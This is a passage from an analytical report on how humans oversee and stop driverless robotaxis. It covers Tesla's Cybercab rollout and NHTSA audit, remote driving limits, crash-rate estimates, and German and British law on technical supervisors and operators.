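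Experiments could replace some of the invented numbers. In 2019 the consortium called for research into which deterrents work best and whether passengers should be able to cancel a stop they have requested. Takeover studies are a poor substitute because most of their volunteers knew that driving was part of their task, whereas a robotaxi passenger can reasonably be looking at a phone.

A better experiment would expose passengers in a simulator or on a closed track to both real ADS errors and manoeuvres that only look alarming. Some passengers would have a pedal, others an uncovered button, and others a covered one. Researchers would count how many real dangers each group caught and how often it stopped the car unnecessarily. The experiment would need to include many uneventful rides, since passengers who expect an emergency will watch the road more closely than passengers on their way home.

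Fleet data would also help. Under its 2025 permission, Zoox had to report each month on unplanned human input, from inside or outside the car, when the ADS could not manage a situation. It also had to report very hard braking and keep video of these events for at least four months. If NHTSA published similar figures for all passenger stop requests, and had someone review whether each was justified, outsiders could estimate the benefits and harms of letting passengers stop the car.

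### A control for responders only

The comparison so far leaves out emergency responders who arrive after the car has stopped. AAMVA argues that responders have long relied on manual controls to handle vehicles safely in an emergency, particularly when a vehicle no longer works. A brake pedal alone could help a firefighter hold the car still, but driving it would also require steering and an accelerator. Because the parking brake must stay on mechanically even without power, a crew may also need a way to release it before they can push or tow the car.

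None of this requires a control within a passenger's reach. A company could put a small control unit behind a locked panel on the outside of the car, with steering, a brake and a very low top speed, and give emergency services a way to open it. Neither a bag nor a frightened rider could then press the pedal, although the company would still have to guard against thieves. Zoox's Rovebot operation suggests that its car can already accept some form of manual control. The remaining question is whether the people who reach a blocked street first may use it or must wait for someone from Zoox.

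## Tesla: from safety monitors to a car without controls

Zoox obtained a federal exemption before charging for rides in a car with no steering wheel. Tesla had not applied for one when, on 3 September 2026, it began carrying passengers in its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla's Austin service had started 14 months earlier with ordinary Model Ys and an employee in the front of each car.

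| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Tesla opens its Austin service with about a dozen Model Ys |
| January 2026 | Tesla starts giving some rides with no employee in the car |
| 20 August 2026 | The Austin fleet appears to be running without monitors |
| 3 September 2026 | The Cybercab carries its first passengers, and NHTSA opens an audit |
| 10 September 2026 | NHTSA orders Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath |
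| 30 October 2026 | Extended deadline for Tesla's answers |
| Early November 2026 | Cybercabs with temporary steering wheels appear around Detroit |
| 13 November 2026 | Tesla offers the Cybercab to private buyers |

### From monitors to empty front seats

Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) describes the first cars as Model Ys with a human observer in the front seat. These safety monitors sat on the passenger side, where they could stop the car but not drive it normally. A stop command that braked hard would have been enough in Tempe, but it would help much less if a car drifted into the oncoming lane, because the car would stop in the path of traffic. Monitors also had to watch a system that rarely failed, which is as hard from the passenger seat as from the driver's.

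In May 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla a nine-page letter of questions about the service, with a June deadline, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. On 1 July it asked for a ride, the fleet size, the plans for a public launch and details of the remote operators, according to Claims Journal's *US Auto Safety Regulator Sought Tesla Robotaxi Ride Last Month* (2025). Tesla answered but requested confidentiality for the whole reply, so NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) is a one-paragraph memo explaining that no public version exists.

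Tesla took more than a year to remove the monitors. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported only that the fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously. Texas records showed that Tesla had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in the state on 4 September, including 45 Cybercabs, according to Shepardson of Reuters. Registration does not show how many of those cars were carrying passengers on a given day.

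Electrek reports that Tesla first offered Cybercab rides to invited shareholders and influencers, some of whom reportedly had to sign non-disclosure agreements, before it opened rides more widely through its app. The service covered limited parts of Austin. Accounts differ on whether Tesla charged for rides at first. Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026) refers to paying passengers, while *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Tesla had not said when fares would begin.

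### Remote driving at up to 10 mph

Tesla told Senator Markey in March 2026 that its remote workers can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. This is remote driving, not remote assistance, so the worker has to notice any obstacles. Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car is limited to 2 mph.

The higher speed matters because the car travels farther during the delay before a remote worker's command reaches it. Suppose the video and the returning command each take 300 milliseconds and the worker needs one second to react. At 10 mph the car travels nearly nine metres before it stops, compared with about one and a half at 2 mph, and it has 25 times the kinetic energy. The real delay could be shorter or longer; Tesla gave the senator neither an average nor a worst case. Tesla also withheld how often its staff intervene, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considered especially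 concerning because they can drive the cars.

The senator's report gives the speed limit, ten miles an hour, but not the circumstances in which Tesla's staff take over. Tesla's rescue sheet for the Cybercab, a guide for emergency crews, describes one likely use: a responder can request control of the car from Robotaxi Support to move it briefly to a safer place. The limit is high enough for that but far too low for finishing a trip in traffic.

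At least one Tesla robotaxi has crashed while a teleoperator was driving it. The teleoperator steered a Model Y into a tree stump, causing little damage, according to *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026), a German news report. It was the first crash that Tesla had attributed to a human teleoperator in a report to NHTSA. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes what is probably the same event, a Model Y crash that the filing classes as a remote operator collision.

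A stump doesn't move, so a poor view of low objects close to the car may explain this crash better than network delay. Either way, an ADS that kept its own collision braking active while a person steered might have prevented the crash. Uber gave up a similar second check in Tempe when it switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's newsletter, counts five teleoperator interventions in NHTSA's latest crash reports and argues that they cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4. The objection holds only if Tesla relies on teleoperators to rescue cars that have not already stopped safely by themselves.

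### What the crash counts can support

Cybercabs had eight crashes in about two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). To calculate a crash rate, an outsider would need to know how many miles the cars drove. The table shows how much the rate depends on that mileage. It assumes that each Cybercab drove 190 miles a day, the average for Waymo's cars, for 60 days. The intervals reflect chance alone.

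| Cybercabs in service (assumed) | Miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 513,000 | 15.6 | 6.7–30.7 |
| 100 | 1.14 million | 7.0 | 3.0–13.8 |
| 300 | 3.42 million | 2.3 | 1.0–4.6 |

Waymo's collision rate in California was 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter of 2026. On these assumptions, the Cybercab's rate could be much higher or much lower. If the cars drove less than 190 miles a day, which is likely for a new service in a small area, every rate in the table would be higher. California's figures include even minor contact, so the two companies' crashes may not be comparable.

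The counts also mix very different events. In September 2026 a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders later reported seeking medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists it as a collision with a fixed object and a minor injury. A monitor would probably not have stopped the car for a pothole, so such cases are little evidence of what the monitors contributed.

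Motorhead finds that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have recently risen faster than its robotaxi miles. This could mean that safety monitors had been preventing crashes, since the increase came as Tesla was removing them. But Tesla was also adding cars and entering new places, and harder streets would also raise the crash rate.

A proper comparison needs separate crash counts and mileage for rides with and without a monitor, ideally on the same streets with the same software. Tesla has not published separate figures. If cars with a monitor crashed six times per million miles and cars without one crashed twice as often, researchers would need nearly four million miles of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each car drove as much as a Waymo, a fleet of 420 would cover four million miles in about seven weeks, so the lack of published data is a bigger obstacle than the time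 needed to collect it.

### How Tesla certified the Cybercab

Texas authorises companies to run driverless vehicles but does not approve individual models, so federal standards are the main check on the Cybercab's equipment. Tesla certified that the car meets all the standards that apply to it. On the day of the launch, NHTSA opened an audit of that certification covering an estimated 1,000 cars (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). One main question is how far Tesla relied on its decision that some standards do not apply.

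Tesla says the Cybercab already complies, so it needs no exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). An exemption would limit Tesla to 2,500 cars a year, but Elon Musk, its chief executive, wants to build millions. It could also bring conditions like Zoox's, which include a ban on selling the cars to the public.

A reasonable argument for Tesla's reading of the standards is that a rule about a driver's mirror has no obvious purpose in a car without a driver. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects this argument to be the core of Tesla's defence.

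The argument is much weaker for brakes. NHTSA has proposed dropping the pedal requirement for driverless cars, which implies that the requirement already applies to them. The agency also disputed Zoox's certification of its own car, so Tesla would have to explain why the Cybercab is different.

On 10 September, NHTSA ordered Tesla to list the standards it considers inapplicable. The agency also asked about the Cybercab's speed limits and operating area, whether a human can drive it, and whether a passenger can move it using the touchscreen, according to 凤凰网's *无方向盘无踏板，美监管机构要求特斯拉限期解释Cybercab认证问题* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

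If Tesla's touchscreen let an occupant steer or manage the speed continuously, it would count as manually operated driving controls, and NHTSA's proposed brake rule would still require a pedal.

If Tesla fails to answer fully, it risks a lawsuit and civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million, according to *NHTSA Presses Tesla* (Scott, 2026). A single continuing violation would take more than 13 years to reach the cap, which is the figure news reports emphasised.

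Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply and got about four. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's public reply is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential. Test data can be a trade secret, but it is harder to see why a company's interpretation of a published safety standard should be one. Without that interpretation, nobody outside the agency can judge Tesla's legal case.

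NHTSA has not treated the Cybercab as an urgent danger, and the cars kept carrying passengers during the audit, as Zoox's had during its own dispute with the agency. When it announced the audit, NHTSA said it hoped to finish eight rule changes in the coming months, but that existing standards "remain in force" until then. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, expressed support for automated vehicles but also cited the need to ensure "that all of our laws are followed".

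### Cybercabs with temporary steering wheels

In early November, about two dozen Cybercabs were driving around Detroit with human test drivers and temporary steering wheels, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*. Cybercabs in the finished service will have no steering wheel, unlike Waymo's cars, which keep theirs after the test drivers leave.

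In its audit, NHTSA has also asked whether Tesla relied on these removable controls when it certified the car. If it did, the agency wants to know how Tesla can remove them without breaking the rule against disabling required equipment. If it did not, Tesla has to show that the car complies without them. NHTSA describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls, which is consistent with either answer.

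The Detroit cars suggest that recovery crews could carry a steering wheel, fit it to a stalled Cybercab and drive the car off the road. Whether this would save time depends on how long the steering wheel takes to fit and whether the crew would also need a brake and an accelerator.

### How riders and responders can stop the car

*Tesla Cybercab Makes D.C. Debut as NHTSA Signals Major Regulatory Rollback*, a post by a parts seller, describes an emergency stop button as the Cybercab's only physical control. The post is weak evidence, and the claim can only refer to driving controls, since Tesla's own rescue sheet mentions window buttons. The post also doesn't specify whether the button brakes the car immediately or makes the ADS look for a place to stop. The rescue sheet confirms that riders can open the doors from inside even without power, so they can get out once the car has stopped.

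Responders depend heavily on Tesla's staff. The sheet warns that the car can move silently or restart instantly until someone has fully shut it down. It gives these instructions:

- To keep the car still, the crew phones Tesla to request immobilisation, boxes the car in and puts chocks against the wheels.
- To cut the high-voltage power, the crew opens the bonnet and cuts a cable loop twice. If the car has power, Tesla's support staff help to open the bonnet; if it does not, the crew connects an external supply.
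- To move the car, a responder in uniform asks Robotaxi Support for control and must be ready to show identification to a camera on the door pillar.
- To push it, the crew first makes sure that it is in neutral. A tow truck must carry it on a flatbed.

The identity check is a sensible guard against impostors. But it needs a working camera, a data link and someone free to answer, and no one was free to answer San Francisco's dispatchers when they spent 53 minutes on one call to Waymo. Chocks are the only item on the list that a crew can use immediately without Tesla's help, but they hold the car in place, so it stays in the way.

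### Selling the car to private owners

On 13 November Tesla offered the Cybercab to "select customers", according to AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). The car costs $29,990, with a non-refundable deposit of $1,000 and a compulsory "Autonomy Subscription" of $299 a month, the first month included. According to Klender's *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (2026), buyers can use the car for personal travel, and Tesla is aiming for deliveries in Austin in December.

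Three weeks earlier, Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of engineering, had described private sales as a small start that would help the company learn about ownership and fleet management. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) objected that Tesla did not expect to give customers' cars unsupervised driving software until the middle of 2027. A Cybercab that needs supervision is indeed useless, because the person supervising it cannot take over. But Tesla's own Cybercabs already drive unsupervised in part of Austin, and the company could let private ones do the same there. The objection would still hold for trips outside that area.

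Tesla keeps some advantages of a fleet after it sells a car because it still controls the software. It can refuse a trip in bad weather, update every car, collect recordings of difficult junctions and keep a support centre open. A private car would need help about five times a month at Waymo's California rate. Even at ten minutes each time, that is less than an hour of a remote worker's time a month, and the subscription should easily cover the cost.

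The subscription is expensive for the owner, though. At 12,000 miles a year, it comes to 30 cents a mile, compared with 5 cents for a car driven 190 miles a day. An owner who averages 30 mph pays about $9 for each hour they no longer spend driving. Many commuters would pay that, but only if the car can go where they need it to.

Depot maintenance is harder to replace, especially for a car that depends entirely on cameras. The owner of a Cybercab cannot compensate for a dirty lens by driving more carefully. Tesla could have the car check its cameras and not start if it finds a problem, or drive itself to a service centre while it still safely can. Once the car can no longer drive safely, the owner would need a flatbed truck, even for a fault that would let someone drive an ordinary car home.

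Liability could become simpler in one respect, because nobody can blame an owner for bad driving in a car without controls. Disputes over maintenance would remain. A private buyer also has to accept the contract Tesla offers, while a company buying a fleet could negotiate the terms.

The biggest change is in the effect of halting the cars. Because the car has no steering wheel, its owner cannot get around an order to stop using the software by driving manually, so a halt would work as well on private Cybercabs as on a fleet. A two-month halt would also leave the owner with an immobile car and, unless Tesla waived them, about $600 in subscription fees.

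The first Cybercab buyers could lose the use of their cars as a result of NHTSA's audit. If the agency finds that the Cybercab does not meet the brake standard, it can order a recall, and Tesla could not add a pedal through a software update. Before taking a non-refundable deposit, Tesla should tell buyers what it will do for them if a regulator or Tesla itself takes their car off the road.

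## Germany and Britain: what the law asks of the human

NHTSA's disputes with Zoox and Tesla are mainly about equipment, such as whether a driverless car still needs a brake pedal. German and British law also specify who is responsible for a car when nobody is driving it. Germany requires a technical supervisor who can stop the car and approve unusual manoeuvres. Britain licenses companies to oversee journeys on which nobody in the vehicle can take over.

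### Germany's technical supervisor

In 2021 Germany added rules for Level 4 cars to its road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). They apply to cars that drive themselves within an officially approved operating area. The federal government's bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular service. The implementing regulation, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets out the details.

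The act defines the supervisor as the natural person who can deactivate the car and approve manoeuvres for it. The car's registered keeper, normally the operator in the case of a robotaxi, may delegate the job, as the Library of Congress (2021) notes in its summary of the law. A company has to, because it is not a natural person. The supervisor needs:

- a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering
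- training from the car's manufacturer
- a driving licence for that class of vehicle
- a clean enough record, which rules out anyone with more than three penalty points

An engineering degree helps a supervisor understand a fault message, but it doesn't help much in judging from video whether a lane is clear. The regulation partly deals with this by letting supervisors use assistants, who need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade instead of a degree. Assistants must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. If they have a driving licence, they may approve manoeuvres themselves.

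One person can apparently oversee several vehicles. The act requires the car to operate without permanent monitoring, and the supervision provisions in the act and the regulation set no maximum number of cars per supervisor. They limit the number indirectly, because the keeper must prove that someone can deactivate each car and approve its manoeuvres at all times, and the authorities must withdraw approval for the operating area if that is no longer assured. Waymo's ratio of one remote worker to 43 cars would not in itself break this rule, but a queue like the one in San Francisco might.

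### Who can stop the car, and what happens next

The supervisor and the passengers must both be able to deactivate the driving function at any time. The car must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which the act defines as standing still in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. Germany therefore requires a passenger stop control, on which NHTSA took no position in its brake proposal. But the act does not specify what the control looks like or how soon the car must begin to slow, so the control could differ between companies' cars.

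The car must also stop by itself if it develops a fault that affects its driving, reaches the edge of its operating area or loses its radio link to the supervisor. A network failure could still stop many robotaxis at once, as reportedly happened in Wuhan, but each car would have to look for the safest place to stop.

After such a stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately. Before the car leaves, the supervisor must also investigate why it stopped and whether it needed to, and record the result. If the stationary car endangers traffic, the operator must clear it from the road first and investigate afterwards.

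These rules would probably not have prevented the Cruise robotaxi from dragging a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car moved off to find a better place to stop, so it had not yet reached its final minimal risk condition. A duty to seek the safest place might even have encouraged it to move.

For cars that Germany approves under its own procedure, the regulation also requires a way to drive the car manually. A handset is enough if it limits the car to walking pace and works only within six metres. Faster manual driving requires a driver's seat. A robotaxi without a steering wheel could therefore qualify, and a trained person standing beside it could move it out of the way. The handset resembles the locked control unit that would help responders with a stalled Zoox, but the German rule does not entitle firefighters to use it.

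EU rules also require "dual mode" vehicles, which have a driver's seat as well as a fully automated mode, to be stationary when they switch between manual and automated driving, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). This removes the risk of a hurried takeover, but it also means that an occupant, unlike a safety driver in a test car, cannot take the wheel while the car is moving, even when that would help.

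### A blocked lane, step by step

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a robotaxi's lane on a German street. The opposite lane is clear, but a solid line that drivers may not cross separates the two. Under the act, the case runs as follows:

1. The ADS works out that it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. It stops in the safest place it can find and turns on the hazard lights.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor, such as passing the lorry in the opposite lane, and sends data about the scene.
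3. The supervisor contacts any passengers and checks why the car stopped.
4. The supervisor assesses the proposal, and must approve it if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety.
5. The ADS carries out the manoeuvre, including the steering and braking.

In step 4 the supervisor has to decide only whether the manoeuvre is safe, so they can authorise a harmless breach of the rules that the car may not make by itself. If the data are too poor to judge, the supervisor has no duty to approve anything and the car stays where it is.

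The German government's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice* explains that the supervisor does not steer the car remotely. Remote driving comes under a separate regulation from 2025, which requires the remote driver to be in Germany. If a defect caused the stop, however, the supervisor must take over the driving on site, from a driver's seat or with the handset, until the defect is repaired.

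If the ADS cannot handle a situation alone, the supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre. The ADS must check the manoeuvre and, if it would endanger anyone, refuse it and return to a minimal risk condition. American companies say their vehicles already do this, but in Germany it is a condition of approval. As in Austin, such a check may not catch a false statement of fact.

The procedure takes a person longer than answering a quick question. If each case took five minutes, Waymo's roughly 19,600 remotely assisted stops a week would need about 1,630 hours of work, or 41 full-time staff, which would be manageable for a fleet of 3,000 cars. A sudden surge would be harder to handle. If each of the 829 Waymo cars in San Francisco's blackout had raised one such case, the last car would have waited about an hour with 70 people on duty.

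### Who answers for a wrong approval

Suppose the supervisor approves the manoeuvre without noticing an oncoming cyclist, and the car hits the cyclist. German law makes the keeper liable for harm the vehicle causes in operation, so the cyclist can claim from the keeper's insurer without proving fault. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste put the limit for personal injury at €10 million, twice the usual amount.

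The supervisor is personally liable only for breaching a duty intentionally or through negligence. The law presumes that a human driver was at fault until the driver proves otherwise, but makes no such presumption about a supervisor. The manufacturer may also be liable, for example if the ADS should have rejected the manoeuvre. A new EU directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, confirms that software counts as a product for liability purposes.

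This arrangement protects the cyclist well but leaves the insurer to recover the money from whoever made the mistake. The parliamentary researchers find that claims against manufacturers are often slow or unsuccessful because software faults are hard to prove and outsiders have limited access to the data.

Keepers must store data including the time of each approved manoeuvre, the commands sent to the car and the network delay. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority, can demand these records, and so can an injured person who needs them for a claim. A wrong approval that hurt nobody, as in Austin, would not lead to an injury claim, but it should still leave a record that the authorities could examine.

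Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry's association, proposes letting a company hold the supervisor's role. This would suit a service that runs day and night with changing shifts, and it would be fairer to an engineer who might otherwise answer for a staff shortage the employer caused. The risk is that no individual would feel responsible for refusing a doubtful manoeuvre. A reasonable compromise would be to make the company the supervisor but require it to record which qualified person made each decision.

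### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so, while an authorised automated feature is engaged. The term could cover someone at the wheel of a Level 3 car, or of a Level 4 car that still has driving controls.

While the feature drives, the user-in-charge generally commits no offence through the way the car is driven, for example if it runs a red light. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*, a law firm's guide, lists among the exceptions the period after the car issues a "transition demand", which requires the user to take control.

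This immunity applies only in a vehicle that the authorities have approved for automated use, so it would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe. A safety driver in an unapproved prototype is still responsible for the driving.

A passenger in the back of a robotaxi is not a user-in-charge, and neither is the owner of a car without controls. If Tesla sold the Cybercab in Britain, even a privately owned one would need a licensed operator to oversee its journeys.

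### Journeys with no user-in-charge

For a "no-user-in-charge" journey, the British act divides responsibility between two roles, and one company may hold both. The authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a public register will show which company holds this role for each authorised vehicle, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. The licensed operator oversees the journey. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes this job as detecting and responding to problems during the trip.

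This division would be useful in a case like San Francisco's blackout, where the self-driving entity would be responsible for software that sent too many requests for confirmation, and the operator for having too few people to reply. Both can face fines and other civil sanctions. Someone hurt by the car would normally claim from its insurer, which under a 2018 act pays first and can then claim against whoever was responsible.

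The act leaves later regulations to define much of the operator's work, including the conditions for a licence. It does not settle whether a remote worker may drive the car or only advise it, or how many cars one worker may oversee. A British operator's staff could therefore have more or less power than a German supervisor.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must also publish a statement of safety principles, after consulting the industry, road users and road safety groups. The statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. The principles must aim for cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher and harder to measure than the one Waymo uses, which compares its cars with the average driver.

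### The British pilots from 2026

In June 2025 the British government announced that companies could run small passenger pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026. It planned to bring the rest of the act into force in the second half of 2027. According to Net Zero Compare, the pilots use a separate permit for automated passenger services, and the permit holder may be a different company from the self-driving entity or the operator. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

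Starting with pilots lets the government see how remote staff cope with real passengers before it sets the rules for operators. But the first passengers will travel before the full system of authorisation and licensing exists. The pilots would be most useful if their permits required companies to report stoppages, passenger stop requests and mistakes by remote staff.

### Three differences from the United States

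| Question | Germany | Britain, with no user-in-charge | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a particular person be responsible? | Yes, a qualified natural person | No, a licensed operator | No general federal rule; California sets duties for companies' remote staff |
| What can that person command? | Deactivate the car, and approve or specify a manoeuvre that the ADS carries out; after a defect, drive the car manually on the spot | Depends largely on regulations still to come | Varies by company, from advice at Waymo to remote driving at up to 10 mph at Tesla |
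| Who answers for a wrong command? | The keeper, even without fault; the supervisor if negligent; the manufacturer for a defect | The operator and the self-driving entity, through sanctions; the insurer pays first | Depends on state law, contracts and the facts |

The US exemptions come closest to the German rule, since NHTSA required Zoox to have a trained remote assistant on duty during its demonstrations. But that condition applied only to Zoox's exemption, while the German duty applies to every Level 4 vehicle in regular service.

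The main advantage of German law is that it defines in advance what the human may do. If a German supervisor approves a dangerous manoeuvre, a court can compare the decision with duties written into the act. A US court might first have to decide whether the worker was an adviser or a driver. Britain's arrangement is simpler for passengers and junior staff because it places the duties on companies that can afford to meet them.

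### Trials still rely on people in the car

Germany legislated early but does not yet have a driverless service. The KBA told the parliamentary researchers that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit on 27 April 2026. Bitkom considers the move from trials to regular operation stalled. The main reason given in studies and by companies is the lack of common international rules, which makes it hard to sell the same vehicle in enough countries to cover its cost. The supervisor requirement may add to that cost, but it can hardly be the main obstacle if one supervisor and a team of assistants can cover many cars.

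The law is stricter during trials. A technical supervisor must be on site and monitor the car continuously, and someone there must be able to override the ADS. The KBA can waive many other rules for a trial, but not this one. Test staff therefore do the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge thought people do badly, while the supervisor of an approved car mostly waits for requests.

Volkswagen's ride service company, MOIA, has developed an electric van for this market, the ID. Buzz AD. Volkswagen aimed to start a robotaxi service for business customers in Germany in 2026, and Mercedes-Benz had a similar plan for its S-Class. No Level 4 permits were in force in April, so MOIA's automated tests on public roads still needed a supervisor on site. To remove the supervisor, the company needs an operating permit or EU type approval. The EU route so far covers only small series of up to 1,500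 vehicles a year, half the number Waymo had on the road in March.

Waymo is at an earlier stage in Munich. Its *Servus München* (25 August 2026) announced that manually driven cars would start mapping the streets within weeks. Waymo will then test the cars with specialists at the wheel, and hopes to open to the public towards the end of 2027. It will then need supervisors and assistants who meet the German requirements, so it cannot simply connect the new cars to its existing remote staff.

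Uber also has plans for Munich. The Croatian company Verne opened a robotaxi service in Zagreb in April using Pony AI's driving system, so the headline of Euronews' *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich* (2026) is mistaken in calling Munich's robotaxis the EU's first.

Waymo began preparing in London with specialists at the wheel. By late August 2026 it had applied for a licence to launch there within the year, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Is Expanding to Germany* (2026). Uber and the British developer Wayve announced plans in 2025 for a London pilot with no safety driver, and Apollo Go is also testing in the city. The pilot scheme allows companies to remove the safety driver but does not require them to, so an announced London launch date is not evidence that the cars will run without one.
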